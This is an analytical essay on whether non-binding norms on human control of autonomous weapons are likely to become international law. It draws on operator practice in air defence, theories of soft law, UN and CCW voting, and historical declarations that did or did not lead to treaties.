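Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that armies create norms by developing, testing and using weapons, often long before diplomats discuss those norms. By a norm they mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which may be unwritten and have no legal status.

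Engineers might automate a task because people are too slow at it. Operators then learn to watch the machine and approve what it proposes. If the system seems to work, other armies buy it, and instructors teach the new division of labour as standard practice. By the time governments ask how much human involvement is appropriate, a small amount may already look normal.

Bode and Tom Watts tested the idea on air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They concluded that decades of automation had left operators with a minimal role in particular decisions to fire, and that governments had accepted this without debating it. One accident they examined occurred in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew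 had very little time to question this. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had been taught to trust its software.

Humans were formally responsible for both attacks, but Bode and Watts argue that the operators had too little time and information to exercise that responsibility. Their account also casts doubt on a common argument in the CCW talks, that any rule must leave room for ship-defence guns because navies have used them for decades. In Bode's view, this is how a practice becomes a norm, as people come to accept it because it is familiar.

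But air defence may be a special case. A crew facing a missile has seconds to act, and the targets are mostly machines. An army that accepts automatic fire against missiles could still refuse it against people. If the anonymous officers' accounts are accurate, quick approvals spread to the bombing of homes in Gaza. That suggests a minimal human role can extend well beyond missile defence, though it does not show that air defence caused the spread.

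### What the two accounts predict

The two accounts are easiest to compare where they predict different things.

| Situation | If directives shape practice | If practice sets the norm |
|---|---|---|
| A useful weapon does not fit the rules | Officials block the weapon or change it | Officials reinterpret the rules or make an exception |
| The wording stays the same for years | The human role stays about the same | The human role shrinks under the same words |
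| A government loosens the wording | Practice changes afterwards | Practice has usually changed already |

Secrecy prevents a good test of the first prediction, since the Pentagon does not disclose what its reviewers have blocked.

At first, Bode's account seems to do better on the second. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has not changed since 2012, while American forces have gone from planning strikes mostly by hand to using software that suggests and ranks hundreds of targets. Defenders can answer that the directive never covered such software, so the human role shrank where no directive protected it. If the House proposal becomes law, researchers could compare how officers review targets before and after the directive covers more of this work, but they would need the armed forces to release the figures.

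The evidence on the third prediction partly supports each side. The changes of 2026 came from political leaders' orders rather than from operators' gradual habits, and leaders who want different practice apparently still think the documents are worth changing. However, both CSIS and Horowitz cite new technology as a reason for updating the directive, and CSIS wants the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software and machines involved in an attack. These proposals look more like attempts to bring the rule into line with what armies already do.

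Both accounts could be right about different rules. An officer who asks what "appropriate" means will probably look at what other officers do, so a directive that relies on this word lets practice define it. A requirement to record why a system chose each target would be harder to weaken through practice, because the record either exists or it does not. If the Pentagon's next directive keeps the human judgement clause but drops the tests and reviews, operators could end up with less control than if it did the reverse.

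## How non-binding norms become law, or replace it

The defenders' second reply to the critics is that the principles may become binding law. A treaty is harder to escape than a directive, which a later defence secretary can undo.

Non-binding norms could become law in four ways. Diplomats might use a declaration as the draft of a treaty. The states that endorse it might later negotiate a treaty as a coalition. Judges and military lawyers might use it to interpret existing IHL, without a new treaty. Or it might contribute to customary law. These routes have different requirements, and the human responsibility principles meet some of them much better than others.

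### Why governments choose soft law

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call an agreement hard law if it creates legal obligations, states them precisely, and authorises a court or other body to interpret and apply them. An agreement that is weak in any of these respects is soft to some degree. Even Additional Protocol I is a little soft by this standard, since it uses imprecise words like "feasible" and has no court of its own, while the Guiding Principles are soft in all three respects.

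Abbott and Snidal think governments often have good reasons to prefer soft law. Negotiators finish sooner when the text commits their governments to less, and governments keep more control over their own armies. They can also learn how burdensome a rule is before it binds them, which matters with a technology as new as military AI. States that want different things can at least agree on a first step.

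Guzman (2003) examines what states lose by breaking a promise. A formal treaty, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring all increase that loss, which makes compliance more likely. But when a government damages its reputation by breaking a treaty, no other government gains what it has lost. States that expect some breaches may therefore choose a commitment they would lose less by breaking. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, add that soft law suits states that are unsure whether they will want the same rule later, because a powerful state can change a soft law rule without a formal renegotiation.

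None of these reasons implies bad faith, but the last should worry anyone who expects non-binding principles to become law, since a powerful state can also make a rule less demanding.

### Supplying the draft

A non-binding text is useful as a draft treaty if it is precise enough for negotiators to turn "should" into "shall", some body has the authority to negotiate, and governments want the change. The expert group's elements are much closer to meeting these conditions than the eleven principles of 2019. In its December resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly called on the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the September agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The November 2026 mandate authorizes the group to produce an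 instrument, but the parties have not agreed that it should be binding.

Using a non-binding text as a treaty draft also has a drawback. Negotiators tend to start from the latest agreed wording, so anyone who wants to restore a deleted phrase has to win the argument again. A treaty draft based on the September report would begin without provisions on predictability and traceability, even if the governments that insisted on removing them never joined the treaty. States negotiating outside the CCW could start from that summer's stronger draft, but they could no longer say that everyone had already accepted its wording.

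The Political Declaration would be a poorer starting point for a treaty because it covers everything from drones to payroll software, and a treaty that broad would have to be either very long or very vague.

### Building a coalition

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how norms spread. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments. If enough governments adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, after which others follow quickly, often because they want approval. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Many norms never reach the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink found that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that it also depends on adoption by "critical states", those without which the norm cannot achieve its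 purpose.

After the Guiding Principles appeared, some 30 countries were calling for immediate negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Sauer (2021) in *Stepping back from the brink*. Halfway through the Review Conference of November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of such an instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign's broader count, cited by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, is 130. The counts probably differ because a government can favour a treaty in general without asking for negotiations now.

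The coalition has therefore passed the threshold in numbers, but it lacks the states with the most advanced weapons. The campaign counts only about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Whether these states are critical depends on the treaty's purpose. A treaty without Russia would not have stopped the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, but it could stop its members from buying or building such drones.

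Broad declarations can also make a coalition look larger than it is. According to Stop Killer Robots (2023), the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons built on a joint statement by 70 states the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) notes that the United States joined that statement. Three years after joining, the United States voted against the Assembly's third resolution on the subject. To negotiate a treaty, a coalition needs governments that will accept duties themselves, at least one government that will host the talks, and a forum where opponents have no veto.

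### Interpreting the law that already exists

IHL requires feasible precautions, but no treaty specifies what is feasible for an officer working from a computer-generated list. A non-binding text can help fill that gap. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement between its parties about the treaty's meaning. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that such an agreement need not be binding.

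An agreement on how to interpret a treaty must include the treaty's parties. In a 2014 whaling case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat certain resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as agreed interpretations because Japan had not supported them. The judges accepted that resolutions adopted by consensus may be relevant to interpretation. Consensus drafting, which critics blame for weak content, therefore gives the expert group's report an advantage over the REAIM texts. But the CCW has 128 parties and Additional Protocol I has more than 170, so the report cannot by itself amount to an agreement among all the Protocol's parties.

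Governments that oppose new law may also help this route without meaning to. Türkiye reads every "must" in the September text as an existing obligation, which protects it from new duties, but in doing so it concedes that some states are already bound by the obligations in the text. Sauer quotes a similar Russian position from 2019, that states could deal with any concerns through "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms". A government that relies on existing law can hardly object when others ask what that law requires of an officer who releases an autonomous weapon over a town.

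Someone with authority still has to do the interpreting. A judge deciding whether a 20-second check was enough could cite the Political Declaration's measure on automation bias as evidence that armies knew of the danger and had agreed to train people against it. A military lawyer could act much sooner by putting the same point in a manual. Neither has to wait for a vote in Geneva, so this may be the most realistic of the four routes for now, but it can only clarify existing duties, not add new ones.

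### Becoming customary law

A practice becomes customary international law only if it is general and states believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but they do so as a courtesy, so the practice never becomes law.

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States stated that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. But in December 2025 all three voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons. Whatever the three governments' reasons, their votes are not evidence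 that they feel legally bound to keep humans in control.

The leading statement on how such resolutions affect custom is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which the General Assembly had requested. Some states argued that a long series of Assembly resolutions showed that customary law already prohibited nuclear weapons. The judges replied that resolutions are not binding but "may sometimes have normative value", because they can be evidence that a rule exists or that *opinio juris* is emerging. Whether a resolution provides such evidence depends on its content and the conditions of its adoption, and a series of resolutions may show *opinio juris* developing. But several of the nuclear resolutions had attracted substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, and the judges found that the resolutions clearly showed deep concern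 but did not establish a rule. They also noted that many states still practised nuclear deterrence.

The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually follows in December.

| Year | In favour in committee | In favour in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 166 |
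| 2025 | 156 | 164 |
| 2026 | 163 (October) | – |

Support hardly changed between the votes of 2024 and 2026, as shown by the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The opposition has changed more. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against in committee in 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports only three votes against in committee the following year. In December 2025, six states voted against: Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States. Seven abstained, including China and Türkiye. India neither voted against nor abstained.

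These resolutions have more support than the nuclear ones but make weaker legal claims. In 1961 the UN General Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to the UN Charter by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, so only 54 per cent of the states taking part were in favour. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons got 93 per cent, but it contains almost no legal claim that a state could dispute. In the preamble, the Assembly stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". The only firm prohibition covers weapons that cannot comply with IHL, which are already illegal to use. In the numbered paragraphs, the Assembly mostly asks states to keep working on the subject. A government could vote for all of this without believing that the law requires human control over each weapon.

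The opponents also carry more legal weight than their number suggests. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that included the states whose interests a rule specially affected. For autonomous weapons, these are presumably the states that build and use them, and several of the most important of those states opposed the resolution or abstained.

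State practice also makes it harder for these principles to become customary law. Navies have used automatic missile defences for decades, and Russia has apparently begun testing drones that find their own targets. An army that holds back because its software is not good enough does not help create a custom, which requires restraint that states regard as a legal duty.

Türkiye's denial that the September text reflects custom shows how a government can prevent a consensus text from being used as evidence of custom. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate calls the text a "technical reference". The delegate also pointed to qualifiers in the report's recommendations, which Türkiye considered essential, and asked for the statement to appear in the record and on the Convention's website. That record could be useful later, because a state that objects clearly and persistently while a custom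 is forming is generally exempt from it. If a few other important military powers did the same, a general custom might not form.

### Soft law as an obstacle

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argue that hard and soft law can work against each other, especially when powerful states disagree about who should bear the burden of a rule. Each side then promotes the texts and forums that suit it and uses them to weaken the other side's. Earlier scholars had mostly treated soft law as an alternative or an aid to hard law.

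Their examples include the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. International food standards were voluntary, and governments agreed on them fairly easily until trade law began to refer to them in the 1990s. After that, a standard could decide a trade case, and governments fought over the wording. The 15 hours that American and Russian diplomats spent revising the expert group's report look similar. If a non-binding text may later gain legal weight, governments will bargain over it as if it were a treaty, and it loses the advantage of being easy to negotiate.

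Critics argue that Washington offered the Political Declaration in place of a treaty. On the day the Declaration appeared, Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association traced its motivation to the CCW talks, where many states wanted a binding ban and the United States had resisted negotiating one. The association nonetheless called the Declaration a positive signal and urged governments to start treaty negotiations as well. Critics who see the Declaration as a substitute go further and argue that it made a treaty less likely.

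### What would show substitution

The best evidence that the Declaration was meant to prevent a treaty would be an internal instruction telling diplomats to offer it so that allies would stop asking for one. Governments rarely publish such instructions, but outsiders can check whether states that endorsed non-binding texts lost interest in a treaty, and whether opponents of a treaty kept promoting them.

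Most of the evidence on endorsing states counts against the idea that non-binding norms replace law. Sauer records that Germany called the Guiding Principles a "politically binding regulation" in 2019, which supports Moyes's complaint that some governments treated them as a promise kept. But six years later, Germany and France said the draft elements were ready for negotiation. Belgium and Ireland endorsed the Political Declaration and then helped to lead the push for a treaty at the Review Conference. Britain also endorsed it and still resists binding rules, but it had already said in 2015 that existing law was sufficient. The number of states calling for a binding instrument has roughly tripled since the Guiding Principles appeared, though the non-binding texts may have slowed that growth and delayed Germany's change of position.

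The timing fits the critics' account but does not prove it. The United States presented the Declaration on 16 February 2023. A week later more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments, meeting in Costa Rica, called for a binding treaty, and the expert group met again in March. However, the summit in The Hague was an obvious occasion to present a text on military AI, and the Pentagon had reissued its own directive only three weeks earlier. A government sincerely taking a smaller step would have acted at about the same time as one trying to head off a treaty. The Declaration also covers payroll software, which suggests that it had purposes other than preventing a treaty on autonomous weapons.

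American behaviour since then is hard to reconcile with a steady plan to replace law with non-binding texts. At the Review Conference the United States did prefer optional guidelines to a treaty, as the argument predicts. But it had also turned against some non-binding texts. It supported an Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and voted against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation said the 2025 resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime. The resolution provided only for informal exchanges, including on possible next steps. A government that expected non-binding texts to replace law would have had less reason to worry that this one might lead to such a regime.

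The two administrations may have judged differently, or they may have been responding to different kinds of text. The Declaration commits its endorsers to carrying out its own measures, with no treaty to follow. The Assembly's resolutions keep a subject on the agenda and invite states to consider next steps. If critics are right that non-binding texts can take the place of law, this should happen more often with self-contained texts like the Declaration.

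The Declaration can hardly explain why the CCW has no treaty, because the Russian and American vetoes were enough to prevent one. Non-binding norms would matter more as a substitute for law among the states that could negotiate elsewhere. These states seem to have enough votes to call a conference under Article 8 of the CCW. The non-binding compromise will have delayed a treaty if it leads them to wait for the expert group's 2028 report instead of starting their own negotiations, but it will have served as a draft if they use its text to start negotiations without the opponents.

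## Past declarations that did and did not lead to treaties

Defenders who expect the human responsibility principles to become law can cite earlier declarations that did. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments turned non-binding statements on outer space and biological weapons into treaties within about three years. But these successes don't show that declarations usually lead to law, because other declarations did not. Of the eight cases below, four led to a treaty within five years, and the other four led to one only decades later or not at all.

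Even when a treaty followed a declaration, governments might have negotiated the treaty anyway, so it also matters what the declaration contributed, such as wording, a forum or a deadline.

### Three Cold War treaties

The space principles are the clearest example of a declaration that supplied the text of a treaty. In 1961 the UN General Assembly commended to states the principles that international law applies in space and that no state may claim territory there. In October 1963 it called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and that December it adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) without a vote. Both superpowers supported all three resolutions.

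At first nobody hurried to write a treaty, partly because a UN committee had thought early exploration of the Moon unlikely. Dembling (1997), in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, explains that this changed because by 1966 both superpowers expected to land people on the Moon and wanted rules before either got there. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, the Soviet foreign minister proposed a similar one on 30 May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. Negotiators finished in December, and the treaty opened for signature in January 1967.

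Paul Dembling, a member of the American delegation, writes that the first three articles largely codify the first four paragraphs of the 1963 declaration and caused little argument. The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover all of outer space, as the Soviets wanted, or only the Moon and other celestial bodies, as the Americans wanted. The Americans gave way, and in return the Soviets agreed to consider American proposals on sharing scientific information and on access to each other's sites.

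Neither side gave up much, because ground-based missiles were a cheaper and more accurate way to deliver nuclear weapons than bombs in orbit, and the treaty restricts neither those missiles nor spy satellites. Verification had also become less of an obstacle. In 1960 President Eisenhower wanted the UN to verify every launch, but by 1963 the United States thought its own tracking stations were good enough.

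One of the space principles resembles the human responsibility principles. In 1963 states declared that they bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and that a launching state is liable for damage. Both statements went into the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. A 1972 convention made the launching state liable for any damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. A vague statement about responsibility can therefore become a precise rule. This was easier for space objects because investigators only have to find out who launched the object, rather than decide whether somebody exercised enough judgement.

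On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He also supported a draft treaty that Britain had presented that summer. The Soviet Union objected that biological and chemical weapons belonged in one treaty, and many non-aligned governments tended to agree.

The Soviets changed their position 16 months later. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Henry Kissinger on 30 March 1971, reports that they had just submitted a separate draft treaty on biological weapons, very similar to the British one. Guhin thought the Soviets were assuming that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons. The biological weapons convention opened for signature in April 1972, but the United States did not ratify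 the Protocol until 1975.

Historians usually explain Nixon's decision by the doubtful military value of biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it didn't need germs to deter one. The United States also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy. The announcement probably made the British draft more credible, but it didn't start the talks, because the draft was four months older.

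In the same announcement, Nixon renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons but kept a stock for retaliation. The parties to the 1972 biological weapons convention promised to keep negotiating in good faith on chemical weapons, but did not produce a treaty until 1993. Although both subjects were negotiated in the same forum, a major difference was that armies still took gas seriously as a weapon. The chemical treaty also includes inspection, which the biological one does not. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological programme after signing, so the lack of inspectors may even have made signing easier.

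Inspection was the main obstacle to a ban on nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how public fear of radioactive fallout pushed the nuclear powers towards a moratorium. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. Experts from East and West then met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would start on 31 October.

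The three powers stopped testing after a rush of last-minute tests, but they could not agree on how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the site of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets suspected the Americans of wanting to spy. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the same conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq.

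By the spring of 1960 the two sides had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. According to a history from the Hoover Institution, they were close to agreement. Then the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks stalled. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

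The treaty came in August 1963, nearly two years after the moratorium collapsed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was building its own bomb. In July he dropped his demand for a complete ban. Negotiators then needed only ten days to write a treaty banning tests in the air, under water and in space, all of which the other side could detect without inspectors.

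The treaty was also narrower than the moratorium, which had covered underground tests too. Kimball and Boese report that Kennedy won the US military's support by promising a vigorous programme of underground testing, which continued for three decades. The moratorium probably contributed most through the accompanying talks, in which the two sides learned which tests they could agree to ban.

### Cluster munitions and the Oslo deadline

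Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. By 2006 the CCW parties had been discussing the problem for years, with arguments much like those about autonomous weapons today. Borrie (2009) writes in *Unacceptable Harm* that a report led by the lawyer Timothy McCormack recommended non-binding guidelines on best practice, which McCormack thought more achievable than a new protocol. Britain read the report as showing that existing law was adequate. The United States, Russia and China called talk of a treaty premature.

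That March, John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who attended many of the talks, warned a group of governments that a mandate only for discussion from the CCW's coming Review Conference would be worse than no mandate. He thought it would keep states occupied for years and let opponents accuse anyone who worked elsewhere of undermining the process. In November the conference produced largely the outcome he had feared. According to Reaching Critical Will, Norway announced in its closing statement that it would hold its own conference in Oslo to start work on a ban.

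The Norwegians hoped for about 30 governments, and 49 came. After a day and a half, 46 of them endorsed a declaration. The Arms Control Association listed Japan, Poland and Romania as the only participants that declined. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed away, but Britain, France and Germany joined, which surprised many of those present.

The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007) committed states to conclude a binding treaty by 2008 and named the cities where they would next meet. The treaty would ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but the declaration did not specify which ones those were. Germany wanted to include a definition, but Norway left it out because any definition would have driven some governments away.

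"Unacceptable harm" was as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it did not stay vague, because the governments had given themselves less than two years to define it. Borrie describes how the burden of proof shifted during that time, so that a government that wanted to keep a particular weapon had to show it was safe enough. Several hoped to exempt bomblets that destroy themselves if they fail to explode on impact. Then a Norwegian government scientist, Ove Dullum, and co-authors from campaign groups published a study of the best-known model, the M-85, which convinced many delegations that self-destruct devices were not an adequate solution.

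Human Rights Watch counted 94 countries behind the process that led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions while the talks were still going on. Negotiators adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, and the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports that 94 states signed it that December. The United States influenced the result from outside, through allies that insisted on an article that lets them continue to fight alongside countries that use the weapons.

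Borrie is wary of ranking the causes. Campaigners tend to credit their lobbying, while diplomats tend to credit their own skill. Others point to the summer 2006 war in Lebanon, which left villages full of unexploded bomblets just before the Review Conference. Borrie thinks luck also helped, although people had to be ready to use it.

The Oslo Declaration is a better precedent for setting a negotiating deadline than for letting a norm develop over time. The endorsing states promised to negotiate a treaty without promising to stop using cluster munitions in the meantime. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) describes the declaration as launching the treaty process.

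### Bombing from the air

Governments took far longer to agree on air raids. In the winter of 1922–23, legal experts from six countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, met in The Hague and drafted rules of air warfare. The draft rules allowed pilots to bomb only military objectives and banned bombing to terrorise civilians. Governments never adopted the draft as a treaty.

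*Introducing Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Baker, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the strategic interests of the major industrial powers. It cites the historian Peter Gray, who called the outcome "a political and legal failure", and mentions that aircraft gave Britain a cheap way to police its empire. At the Geneva disarmament conference ten years later, which also failed, Britain proposed to abolish bombing except for police purposes in outlying regions.

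In September 1938, after German and Italian aircraft had bombed Guernica and Japanese aircraft had bombed Chinese cities, the League of Nations Assembly unanimously resolved that the intentional bombing of civilians was illegal. It called this principle a necessary basis for later rules but set no date for writing them. Germany, Italy and Japan had left the League, and the United States had never joined. Within a few years most of the major powers were bombing cities.

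States finally put general rules on bombing into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I, which kept some of the wording experts had drafted in 1923. Their draft defined a military objective as something whose destruction would give a "distinct military advantage", and the Protocol requires a "definite" one. A defender of declarations could therefore count this as a success, though it took 54 years. How much the draft contributed is hard to tell, because governments in 1977 could also draw on their experience of a world war and Vietnam.

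### Three promises that have stayed non-binding

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads from service without a treaty or inspections, and without planning to negotiate either.

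The usual explanation is that Bush was in a hurry. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and Bush's administration feared losing track of small nuclear weapons scattered across several republics. The treaty on long-range weapons that he and Gorbachev had signed in July had taken nine years to negotiate. Short-range weapons had also lost much of their purpose once Soviet troops began leaving central Europe.

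Few other declarations have changed as much so quickly as the 1991 US and Soviet pledges to cut tactical nuclear weapons, but the pledges did not lead to binding law. Once the warheads were gone, neither government had much reason to negotiate about them. Russia later came to value the weapons it had kept, and the United States accused it of not fully keeping its promises. Without agreed inspections, they could not settle the dispute. Thirty-five years later, no treaty specifically limits these weapons.

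The Montreux Document of 2008 covers private military companies, on which armies had come to depend. In Iraq the United States employed about as many contractors as soldiers, though most of the contractors were unarmed. Switzerland and the ICRC had already brought governments together to clarify the law when guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in September 2007. The 17 states that finished the document included the United States, Britain, France and China. It does not address whether states should use such companies at all. It restates existing law, recommends some 70 practices, and states that it creates no new obligations.

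A UN working group on mercenaries wanted a treaty on private military and security companies, and governments have discussed one at the Human Rights Council since 2010 without agreeing on it. In 2017 the council asked a group of states to "elaborate the content" of a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", wording close to what the CCW parties chose in November 2026. Still, parts of the non-binding Montreux Document became enforceable by other means. Companies drew up a code of conduct based on it. Swiss law now requires security firms in Switzerland that work abroad to join the code, and the US State Department requires membership of the code's oversight body for some contracts.

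Baker and colleagues call the Montreux Document very influential and recommend it as a model for autonomous weapons if the CCW talks reach a stalemate. Their group of experts, which met in Canberra in 2019, drafted six principles on that pattern, including that humans are responsible for the use of the weapons. The Montreux precedent supports their approach if the aim is better practice, but is discouraging for anyone who hopes that such a document will lead to a treaty.

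The cyber norms had the widest backing of the three. In July 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how governments use computer networks. Under one of them, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure by cyberattack "contrary to its obligations under international law", a qualifier much like the one in principle (e) of the Guiding Principles. The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

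The next group of experts ended in 2017 without a report because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. Governments have since reaffirmed the norms and agreed to create a permanent UN forum. Russia, which opposes new law on autonomous weapons, wants a treaty on cyber operations, while the United States and its allies have said that existing law and the norms are enough. States adopted a treaty on cybercrime in 2024, but it is mainly about police cooperation.

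### The cases compared

The years in the table run from the declaration to when the treaty opened for signature, or to December 2026 if there is no treaty. "Military value" means the value of whatever the declaration or later treaty would restrict.

| Declaration | Leading military powers behind it | Perceived military value | Commitment to negotiate within a set time | Ease of checking | Outcome | Years |
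|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space, 1963 | Both superpowers | Low | No, only a request to consider a treaty | Launches easy, cargo hard | Treaty, 1967 | 3 |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States; Soviet Union from 1971 | Low in Washington, higher in Moscow | No, but talks had begun | Hard | Treaty, 1972 | 2 |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Disputed above ground, high underground | Start date only | Easy above ground, hard underground | Collapse, then partial treaty, 1963 | 5 |
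| Cluster munitions, 2007 | Britain and France; not the United States, Russia or China | Moderate for those who joined, high for others | Yes, treaty by 2008 | Fairly easy after use | Treaty, 2008 | 2 |
| Air warfare, 1923 and 1938 | Most in 1923, fewer in 1938 | High | No | Damage easy, intent hard | Treaty, 1977 | 55 and 39 |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | United States, Soviet Union | Low at the time | No | Hard | No treaty | 35 |
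| Private military companies, 2008 | United States, Britain, France, China | High | No | Moderate | No treaty | 18 |
| Cyber norms, 2015 | All | High | No | Hard | No treaty | 11 |
| Human responsibility, 2019 | All in 2019, fewer since | High | No, only a report due in 2028 | Hard | No treaty | 7 |

Support from the leading powers does not predict whether a declaration will lead to a treaty. They backed the cyber norms and the Montreux Document, neither of which has led to one. Most of them stayed away from the Oslo conference on cluster munitions, yet a treaty followed in less than two years. Ease of verification is no better a predictor on its own. The bombing of cities was easy to observe, but declarations against it did not produce a treaty, whereas a treaty banned biological weapons even though almost nobody could see inside the laboratories.

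Military value fits the outcomes best. Governments soon wrote treaties on things that the member states could do without, but not on bombers, contractors or cyberattacks. The nuclear initiatives are the exception, since both sides considered the weapons expendable but made no treaty. In two of the successes, negotiators first removed what armies valued most, leaving gas out of the ban on germ weapons and underground explosions out of the ban on nuclear tests.

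All four successful declarations also had some path to treaty negotiations. Talks on biological weapons were already under way, talks on nuclear tests had a fixed starting date, and talks on cluster munitions had a deadline. On space, the General Assembly repeatedly asked its committee to consider a treaty. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* records one such request in December 1965, a year before the Assembly approved the text. But negotiations were not always enough, and the disarmament conference of 1932–34 ended without a treaty.

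### How much eight cases can show

The even split between successes and failures results from how the cases were chosen, so it can't be used to estimate how often declarations lead to treaties. Even if only five declarations in a hundred did, one could still pick four of those five and four failures. The real proportion is probably well below half, because people remember declarations that preceded famous treaties and forget the rest.

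With so few cases, the pattern could also be luck. If someone filled in the four explanatory columns by tossing a coin for each "yes" or "no", any one column would have about a 7 per cent chance of matching the outcomes, or their opposites, with at most one exception. The chance that at least one of the four would do so is about 25 per cent. Military value fits the outcomes with one exception, so the match is suggestive but not strong.

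Hindsight can also bias judgments of military value. We may call atmospheric tests expendable because governments gave them up. Burr and Montford quote the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued in April 1963 that only testing "in all environments" could secure superiority in nuclear weapons. If we rate the tests as highly valuable on that basis, the pattern has two exceptions. A fairer study would have someone unfamiliar with the outcomes rate each weapon from documents written before its outcome was known.

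The cases are also not independent of each other. Dembling lists the test ban among the precedents for the space treaty because it had already prohibited nuclear explosions in space. Three of the four successes date from 1963 to 1972, when two superpowers could settle a question largely between themselves, while three of the four declarations without a quick treaty came in 1991 or later. Treaties may have become harder to negotiate. The cluster munitions treaty counts against that explanation, but it is only one case.

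Finally, a declaration that has not yet led to a treaty may still do so. The air warfare rules would have looked like a complete failure in 1970, and the cyber norms are only 11 years old.

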